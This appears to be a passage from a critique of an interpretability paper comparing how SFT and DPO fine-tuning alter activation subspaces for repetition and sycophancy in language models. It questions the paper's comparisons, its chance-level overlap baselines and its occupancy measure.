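With DPO, the models trained in opposite directions scored almost the same, and on one measure of repetition their order was reversed. DPO may have preserved the geometry only because it had little effect on the behaviour. A fair comparison would use SFT and DPO checkpoints that changed the behaviour by the same amount, much as steering experiments can compare models at an equal level of side effects. The paper does plot behaviour against the angle from the base subspace during training, which is the right kind of graph for this comparison.

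The overlap should also be compared with chance. In the base model, 26 neurons represent repetition, and nine dimensions hold 90% of their variance. If the subspace has nine dimensions, two random subspaces of that size would overlap by 9/26, or 0.35, on average. For sycophancy, with eight dimensions among 92 neurons, chance overlap would be only 0.09. The 0.70 overlap for repetition is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the difference in how much SFT changed the two behaviours' geometry may be larger than the overlaps of 0.70 and 0.79 suggest.

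The evidence about occupancy and gain is weaker still. The study measures occupancy as the average squared distance from the subspace's origin for examples with the behaviour, minus the same average for examples without it. This measure would not change if a group of states moved from −1 to +1 along some direction. The paper reports that its results for occupancy and gain varied with the behaviour, the type of activation data and the estimator. It therefore shows that these SFT runs moved the subspace further than these DPO runs did, but not how DPO changes behaviour when DPO succeeds.
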